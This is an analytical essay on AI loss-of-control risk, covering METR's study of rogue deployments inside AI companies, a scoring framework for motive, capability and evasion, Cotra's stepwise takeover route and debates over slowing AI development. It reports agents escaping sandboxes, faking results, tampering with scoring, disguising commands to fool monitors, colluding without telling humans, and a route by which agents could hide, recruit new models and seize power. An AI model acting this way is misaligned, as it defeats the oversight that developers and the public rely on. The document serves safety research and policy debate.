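Bengio and colleagues concentrate on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine people's control, for example by disabling oversight or hiding what they do. People can also lose control passively if they come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) covers both forms and adds that people might deliberately release highly autonomous agents. Some projects already have agents that earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs, and some scientists fear that such agents could become something like an invasive species online.

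A half-baked system could contribute to passive loss of control without hiding anything or resisting anyone. Researchers have found some early evidence of the habits that would lead to it. Bengio and colleagues describe a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. These results are very far from a society that can't govern itself, and Bengio and colleagues call the larger possibilities highly speculative.

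### What an escaped system would need

Active loss of control is much harder for a system to bring about. The system would have to keep working for weeks or longer, obtain computers and money, avoid notice, and survive people's attempts to remove it. The Slammer worm spread with 376 bytes of code, whereas a copy of Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, would take up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, and few computers could run it. An agent could instead leave small programs on other machines and direct them from a single location, but then shutting down that location might be enough to stop it.

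Bengio and colleagues had mixed evidence in early 2026. In one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers. In other tests, models did well at several tasks involved in obtaining computing power, but could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies use. An escaped system would have to combine all of these abilities over a long period in the real world. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time could not do this, and concluded that those systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control.

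The system's surroundings also matter. Bengio and colleagues distinguish between how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A customer-service chatbot has no way to rent a thousand computers, but the same model could do so easily if it managed a company's cloud account.

### METR's study of rogue deployments

The most detailed study of whether agents could escape control is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored these models. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running on their own without human knowledge or approval. AI companies are an obvious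 place for this to happen because they have huge amounts of computing power and already run agents internally.

METR organised its evidence into motive, opportunity and means. The likely motive is ordinary. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that models usually work with a limited computing budget, so getting more would help them finish their tasks. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular older model, but the account for it had run out of credit. Opus reasoned that the scorer would check only the output, so it searched online for a free AI model and used that instead. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions when tasks were hard, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

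To study opportunity, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a malicious model. He managed to disable or fool the monitoring software with modest effort. But he planned this in private notes, and METR thinks the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had read those notes. A model would have more trouble hiding its plans, because the most capable models of the time had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. This protection weakens as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down.

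The agents' main weakness was in means. They could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much worse at strategy and stealth. The researcher gave Anthropic's best internal models 32 plans for evading its monitoring, half of them good and half bad, and the models could barely tell them apart. They also made obvious mistakes, such as disguising commands in ways that made them more conspicuous. They weren't good at raising money either. 80,000 Hours reports that Claude Opus 4.7 made nothing in four attempts when given $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as possible.

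METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a sizeable one from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The researcher estimated that Anthropic would catch a misbehaving model within a few days, or weeks at most.

This kind of protection could disappear quickly. As an invented example, suppose a company has a 20% chance each day of noticing a rogue deployment. The deployment then has about a 1 in 800 chance of lasting 30 days (0.8³⁰). If better stealth cuts the daily chance of detection to 2%, the deployment has about a 55% chance of lasting that long (0.98³⁰).

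METR's study was a pilot with generous terms for the companies. The companies could not veto the report, but they could remove private information from it. They could also withdraw without anyone finding out, so readers can't know whether another company dropped out. METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that made little difference to its conclusions.

### How the summer changed the picture

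All these assessments rest on evidence from before the summer incidents. Bengio and colleagues published in February, and METR studied the models that companies had between 16 February and 16 March. The Singapore Consensus came out in July, but its experts had met in May. In it, Bengio and colleagues state that current capabilities "remain insufficient to allow a loss of control", but they cite the February report, so this is not independent confirmation.

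METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned to repeat its study in late 2026. It does not seem to have published a second report as of early December. If the length of the tasks that models can finish has doubled every 3.6 months, that length has grown about fivefold since the study ended.

The incidents give some idea of which conclusions are out of date:

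| Ability | Evidence before the summer | What happened in the summer |
|---|---|---|
| Working for a long time | Agents lost track of their progress on long tasks | OpenAI's agents kept joint projects going for five days |
| Getting resources | Models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers | OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a hacked outside machine, but had fixed budgets and apparently no permission to start more agents |
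| Resisting removal | Agents could not have withstood a high-priority effort to shut them down | Hugging Face had to rebuild a cluster to remove what the agents had left there |
| Hiding from people | Agents made obvious mistakes | Most of OpenAI's agents hardly thought about people at all |

The agents had clearly improved at working over long periods and had become harder to remove, but they showed little sign of being able to hide. On 19 July, a later group of agents gained administrator access to the OpenAI cluster they were running on, which might have let them start new agents of their own. But Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that they were so "loud" that OpenAI's security team noticed and shut them down very quickly.

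The view that no AI system could cause a lasting loss of control may therefore still have been right in July, but for a narrower reason than in February. By July, agents could work long enough and break into enough places to be a serious problem, but they still hadn't shown that they could stay hidden from people looking for them.

### Multiplying motive, capability and evasion

In November a team led from Tsinghua University in Beijing tried to express this kind of assessment as a number. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, give each model a score from 0 to 1 for misaligned motive (*M*), harm-enabling capability (*C*) and monitoring evasion (*E*), and multiply them:

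LoC = *M* × *C* × *E*

The three scores come from 29 tests. The motive score includes self-preservation, power-seeking and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The capability score covers autonomy, hacking and knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. The evasion score includes deception and sabotage of the monitoring.

Suppose a model scores 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.5 for evasion. Its overall score is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.12. A more skilful model with 0.9 for capability and 0.9 for evasion, but only 0.05 for motive, scores about 0.04. Multiplying treats all three factors as necessary, so the second model ranks as safer even though its average score is higher.

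Huang and colleagues tested 13 models, which scored between 0.06 and 0.17. They consider these scores too low to enable a loss of control, but the scores look small partly because the factors are multiplied together. A model that scored 0.55 on every factor would get only 0.17 overall. The score is also not a probability, and nobody knows what value would be dangerous.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the score predicts anything by putting the models through 400 simulated cases. In one scenario, an agent short of memory could shut down a rival program and then justify this as routine maintenance to the monitor, an older model called GPT-4.1. A model failed a case if it carried out the harmful action and the monitor didn't catch it.

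The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. That is strong, but with only 13 models, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. Five of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so those five are hardly independent. For individual pairings of a model with a scenario, the correlation was 0.57, which means that the score accounts for about a third of the variation (0.57² is about 0.32). The score seems fairly useful for identifying which models deserve more scrutiny, but much less useful for predicting when they will fail.

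Even a perfect correlation would show only that the score predicts failures in simulations. Nobody can check it against real losses of control, because there have been none. The team built each scenario from the same kinds of motive, capability and evasion that the score measures, so a match between them is less surprising than a match with an independent test would be. Some prompts also push the model towards the misbehaviour. In one scenario, the agent's instructions are to keep a secret copy of malicious code. A model that does so is following a harmful order, which is closer to misuse than to loss of control.

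The score also leaves out the model's surroundings. METR's idea of opportunity includes how well a company protects its computers, whereas Huang and colleagues measure only how good the model is at evasion. A model would get the same score on a sealed test machine as on one with internet access, although that difference mattered a great deal in Anthropic's incidents. The models tested, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also fairly old now, and none of them was involved in the summer incidents.

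The comparisons between models are more useful than the overall number. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini was better at evasion and failed more often, which suggests that capability alone doesn't determine the risk. Most models were good at recognising that they were being monitored, with an average score of 0.71, but the average for sabotaging the monitoring was only 0.21. The results also suggest that developers can reduce the risk without making models less useful. When the team gave one Qwen model extra training on its worst motives, its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%, with little loss of general ability. The rate fell to 22% when the monitor also had information about the tricks the model was prone to.

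### Cotra's route from the attack to a takeover

In August 2026 Ajeya Cotra wrote that the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating known from six months earlier. She had helped lead METR's spring study, so she knew the reassuring evidence well.

The 50% measures distance, not probability. In July, over 1,000 agents worked together for days, whereas six months earlier a typical case of cheating involved a single agent that edited its own tests or opened a file of answers. Cotra argued that another jump of that size in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try very hard to keep a rogue deployment hidden inside an AI company. But the second half of the distance can be much harder than the first. Everest's southern base camp is about 60% of the way to the summit by altitude, and thousands of hikers reach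 it every year, but far fewer people reach the summit.

Cotra's route to a takeover begins with agents secretly starting perhaps 100, 1,000 or 10,000 more agents on a small share of the company's computers. The agents in July had worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group, and Cotra thinks they would probably have started extra agents too if one of them had found an easy way. She gave a date only for this part of the route, expecting frontier agents to be capable of a hidden, lasting foothold within six months, or by about February 2027.

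The obvious objection is that agents are bad at hiding. Cotra answers that July's agents ignored people because they had read that an AI would check their work. The same models can write poetry and give relationship advice, so they know a lot about how people think. If they had read that humans would do the checking, they might have tried just as hard to fool humans. This is a reasonable explanation of July, but not of the spring tests, in which models tried to avoid detection and did it badly. Newer models may be better at it, but METR has not yet published a repeat of those tests.

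The rogue agents would next recruit more capable models. Cotra says companies train new models every few weeks, and rogue agents could invite each one to join them or tamper with its training data to make it loyal. Some evidence suggests that agents would cooperate in this way. No agent in July told a human what was happening, and the agents of 19 July, which ran on a different model from the earlier group, found that group's messages and built on its work.

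But a new model might also refuse, or report the others. Most of the agents on the message board in July had impossible tasks, which gave them a common reason to cheat, and a model with a task it could complete would have less reason to join. In Vaid's networks, the cheating disappeared as soon as the agents got a new problem. Cotra suggests that a rogue group's aims could evolve from passing one test to keeping the group going, but no experiment or incident has shown this yet.

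The hidden group would then grow as the company handed over its research to AI, which Cotra expects companies to do as fast as they can. Eventually the rogue agents would effectively control how the company develops its next models. Staff might not notice, because agents' work is already so sloppy that sabotage would look like an ordinary mistake. The outside investigators had the same problem in August, when they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the evidence.

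This part depends heavily on how long the process takes. Cotra concedes that more time would give people more chances to notice, but she doesn't think it obvious that they would catch a process that took twice as long. If the chance of discovery stayed constant at even 2% a day, a rogue deployment would have only about 1 chance in 1,600 of lasting a year (0.98³⁶⁵). Cotra's argument therefore requires the chance of discovery to keep falling, which she expects because each new model would help the group hide and further weaken the company's security. Whether she is right depends on whether concealment improves faster than detection, and there is very little evidence about that.

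In the last part of the route, governments and armed forces have come to depend on the company's models, so agents that control the company can seize military power. Governments would first have to hand over a great deal, which would be a passive loss of control. They could decide not to, although Cotra thinks competition between countries would push them to do it.

The argument depends on four steps: the foothold, the recruits, the company and the military. If each had a 50% chance of happening once the previous one had, the chance of a takeover would be about 6%. If each had an 80% chance, it would be about 41%. Someone can therefore find every step plausible and still think a takeover unlikely, though even a 6% chance would be a very serious risk.

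Cotra's argument supports the half-baked scenario less directly than it may seem to, because partly capable agents could start the process but would need more capable successors to finish it. Agents able to take over a government would have to be very good at strategy and stealth, so they would no longer be half-baked in the sense that mattered in the spring.

### Slow institutions and societal resilience

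In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue instead that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. They agree that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume that this will end in superintelligence.

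Slow adoption is a stronger objection to the end of Cotra's route than to the middle. Armies and government departments usually take years to adopt new systems. AI companies adopt AI much faster than almost anyone else, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't necessarily stop rogue agents from gaining influence inside an AI company.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This fits METR's finding that agents were good at software and bad at stealth. An agent can learn to write code through hundreds of failed attempts, but it can't learn to stay hidden in a real company that way, because it would be caught. A developer could train agents in simulations, though, so the gap may not last.

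They call for institutional reform and consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues likewise made resilience a separate research area in 2026, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

Resilience is particularly useful against a half-baked system because nobody has to predict which agent will make a bad decision or understand why. If the hospital keeps a second copy of its records where no agent can reach it, the deletion gives the staff a difficult day, but the records aren't lost for good. Resilience would help much less against a rogue deployment inside an AI company, because nobody can recover from an attack they haven't noticed.

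## Whether understanding can come before serious harm

A partly capable agent could already do irreversible damage, and researchers may eventually learn why such agents go wrong. Premise 5 depends on which happens first. "Understanding" here means knowing enough to predict which systems would do serious harm and to prevent that harm. This is much less than a complete explanation of how a model works, which the leading interpretability teams no longer treat as their main goal.

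### Goertzel's reply to the "Scary Idea"

In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote a blog post called *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The Singularity Institute was a research group that worried about superintelligent AI. Goertzel used "Scary Idea" to mean its view that anyone who builds advanced general AI without a provably safe design will very probably end humanity. On that view, researchers need a theory of safe design before they build such a system.

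Goertzel agreed that the ethics of such systems was very important, but doubted that theory alone would get far. He wanted people to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot butlers, and to study their ethics as well as their thinking. Researchers would then develop a solid theory from what they observed before humanity chose its next step, which might be a superhuman AI or a pause.

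Goertzel seems to have been right that understanding would have to come from experiments. Nobody in 2010 could have worked out from theory that a model would recognise signs of a real target when shown them separately, yet explain them away during a task. Anthropic learned this by experimenting on Claude Mythos 5. Amodei (2026) similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone. Studying them, he says, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

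Companies have built the early systems, but the theory that Goertzel wanted next doesn't exist yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent", and says even that is generous. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to seize control. Companies are building more capable systems anyway, so Goertzel's plan is a weak defence of what they are doing.

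The plan also assumed that the early systems would be fairly harmless, because an artificial toddler would be bad at everything, including dangerous things. A half-baked system is like a toddler in some ways but very good at some dangerous things.

### Bess and the case for deferral

The historian Michael Bess reaches the opposite conclusion in *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*. Bess imagines a robot with human-level intelligence and human-like motives that looks for ways to improve itself, as people do when they exercise or study. It redesigns its body and software repeatedly, faster each time, and within weeks its makers no longer recognise it.

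Bess argues that a truly autonomous machine would find ways around the obvious safeguards, such as an off switch or a built-in moral code, while one that couldn't would be controllable but much less useful. Following the precautionary principle, Bess concludes that people should defer autonomous machines indefinitely, until they are completely certain the machines would do no harm.

Bess and Goertzel start from much the same observation. Bess writes that people can't know what such machines are like "until we have actually created them and interacted with them", and that by then it may be much too late. Goertzel took this as a reason to start building. If only building a machine can show whether it is harmless, nobody can be certain beforehand, so Bess's deferral becomes a permanent ban.

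The dilemma also fits the agents of 2026 poorly, because they got around some of their controls without being fully autonomous, and people stopped them. Bess's point about learning too late is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the robot. If one villager dies from eating a deadly mushroom, the others can learn to avoid it. If the whole village eats the mushrooms together, nobody survives to use the lesson. Wiener saw the same problem with nuclear war, which a machine could not learn to fight by trial and error.

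This argument is decisive only for harms that leave nobody able to respond. If an agent destroys a hospital's only records, other hospitals can learn from it, though too late to help that hospital's patients. Trial and error is therefore a tolerable way to learn about many half-baked failures, but not about a permanent loss of control.

### Two clocks

A simple calculation helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Imagine two clocks that each ring once, at a random time. One rings when an AI system first does serious, irreversible harm, and the other when researchers reach an adequate understanding. Suppose that harm arrives at a constant rate *h* per year and understanding at a constant rate *u*, and that neither affects the other. In any short interval, the chances of the two rings are in the ratio *h* to *u*, so the chance that the first ring is harm is

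*P*(harm first) = *h* / (*h* + *u*)

If *h* is 0.1 and *u* is 0.2, harm would take ten years on average and understanding would take five. The chance that harm comes first is 0.1/0.3, or one third. Halving *h* lowers it to 0.05/0.25, or one fifth, and doubling *u* has the same effect (0.1/0.5). These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real rates.

The chance that harm comes before understanding depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If a slowdown halves both, that chance is still one in three, though harm comes later on average. The extra good years are worth having, but a slowdown improves the odds only if it reduces *h* by a larger proportion than *u*. If Goertzel is right that understanding comes from building, a ban would reduce both. Bess's ban would still work if everyone obeyed it, because *h* would then be zero. But if a tenth of the building continued in secret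 and understanding also fell to a tenth of its former rate, the chance would again be one in three.

The rates probably won't stay constant, either. If *h* starts at 0.1 and doubles every year while *u* stays at 0.2, the chance that harm comes first rises to a little over 60%. Amodei has a similar worry, that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

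AI could also speed up safety research, for example by running experiments and reading transcripts. If *u* doubled every year along with *h*, the odds would return to one third, though whichever came first, understanding or serious harm, would come sooner.

There is some reason to expect *h* to grow faster. AI does best at work that a program can score, which includes much of capability research, but there is no agreed score for whether a model is safe. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

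Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a small example of the problem. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on, faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month to catch up, and flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat.

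The calculation also assumes that understanding is permanent, although an explanation of one model may not fit the next. Its least realistic assumption is that the clocks are independent, because people can learn from a small disaster how to prevent a large one.

### Learning from warning shots

A warning shot is a harmful but recoverable incident that reveals a larger danger. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how aviation, healthcare and industry learn from incidents by collecting detailed data on accidents and near-misses, which investigators use to find root causes.

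A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for similar investigations of AI agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would establish what the agents did, whether they tried to deceive people, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, such as a training run that rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the company's planned fixes would remove it.

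Independent researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The most thorough investigations would also require tests that leave out parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. METR acknowledges that all this could take weeks or months.

The six-day investigation by Wijk and colleagues fell well short of that. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and restricted research access to it. This was sensible security, but it made some of the best evidence inaccessible.

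Before the attack, according to The Decoder, METR's spring report had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping sandboxes, faking results or covering their tracks. Despite this warning, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour in July to realise that its own models were responsible.

A warning shot that does real damage gets more attention. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter spoke for METR at a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused model testing for two weeks, invested in more AI monitors, and still had some of its largest planned training runs on hold in mid-August. The attack was not the only reason,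 as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that one of its upcoming models, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

Anthropic found that it had been relying largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It added a program that blocks an escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check that every challenge is solvable, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"). If someone leaves the connection open, the instruction is still clear, but the statement becomes false and gives the model a reason to doubt what it sees.

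Most of these changes make accidents less likely without explaining why the models behaved as they did, so they lower *h* more than they raise *u*. They are still well worth making, because halving *h* improves the odds as much as doubling *u*.

Anthropic also made some progress in finding the causes of misalignment. It suspected that training environments in which models can cheat, or can succeed only by cheating, contribute heavily. When it deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments with such flaws, the model attacked outside systems in simulations, tampered with its own scoring, and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. It had not behaved as badly before this training.

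This is the kind of result Goertzel hoped for, because it identifies a cause that developers can address. It doesn't fully explain the summer's incidents, though, since Anthropic says cheating in training is not their only cause.

### Quieter failures

People can learn only from the failures they notice. Anthropic discovered its own break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. If a company sees ten incidents one year and two the next, incidents may have fallen by 80%, or the company may now be missing most of them.

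Developers can also make failures harder to notice without meaning to. Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs. It tries hard to avoid this because a model could learn to hide its real reasoning, and it has since added safeguards.

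Some failures also take longer to appear. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) notes that more capable models have problems that short tests are less likely to reveal, such as problems with swarms, memory or very long tasks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

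Anthropic had already committed to this in Amodei's September essay. Jurkovic and colleagues did not yet have such access for their October review, but they expect different terms in future. Such access would help a lot with failures that leave traces in the records, but less if a model's written reasoning stopped reflecting what it was doing.

### How much time pacing buys

If understanding of AI is falling behind, people can try to give researchers more time to catch up. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

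Amodei's September essay argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. Under one proposed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models.

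Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time these measures would add. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran their own calculations using the same group's forecasting model, so their figures are not independent of those estimates.

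| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months (Lifland) |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |

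Lifland's figures are medians, and the waiting-period estimates assume that developers follow the rule throughout the period of rapid AI progress. The training delay has a small effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, although Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Waiting periods also have a limited effect, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

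These estimates measure only how much later powerful AI arrives. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much safer, the pause could be worth far more than three days. Outsiders can't easily check whether it does. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved on to later training stages anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause.

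The two clocks give a rough estimate of how much time would be enough. Suppose a measure removes all risk of harm for *T* years, after which *h* returns to 0.1, and understanding arrives at a rate of 0.2 a year throughout. The chance that harm comes first is then one third multiplied by e^(−0.2*T*). Three days make almost no difference. A delay of 126 days lowers the chance from 33% to 31%, one year to 27% and two years to 22%. Lowering it to 5% would take about nine and a half years. With these invented rates, Amodei's extra year or two would help noticeably, but making the risk very small would take many years, which is closer to Lifland's view.

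### The case against slowing down

Amodei opposes a full stop. He calls it "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because he thinks people can build it safely, and because it could bring great benefits. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and if AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, a long delay would mean many more such deaths.

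The argument from competition gives a company a strong reason not to stop alone. In an example from another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, things have an 80% chance of going well if a careful company builds powerful AI quickly, and only a 60% chance if anyone else does, so the careful company makes the outcome worse by dropping out. But the example doesn't count against an agreement under which everyone slows down, because it compares racing only with stopping alone. A 20% chance of things going badly is a good reason to look for such an agreement.

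Slowing down can also backfire. annawang warns that delaying training could create an overhang, in which researchers keep finding better methods while they wait and the next model improves by a larger jump. People would have fewer intermediate models to learn from, which is the part of Goertzel's argument that still applies. annawang's proposal avoids an overhang by letting training continue and restricting how companies use the new model in the meantime.

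Other critics think Amodei's measures are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing to 50 is not enough and the driver should stop. After reading the second essay, Häggström thought 85 was a fairer figure than 50. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small.

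The disagreement is partly about how fast *u* is. If researchers are close to an adequate understanding, a short delay could be enough, and a long one would lead to deaths for little gain. If they are decades away, neither delay will make much difference. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could not slow down for several years by itself without losing that lead.

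Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would want American companies to resume research as slowly as they could without losing.
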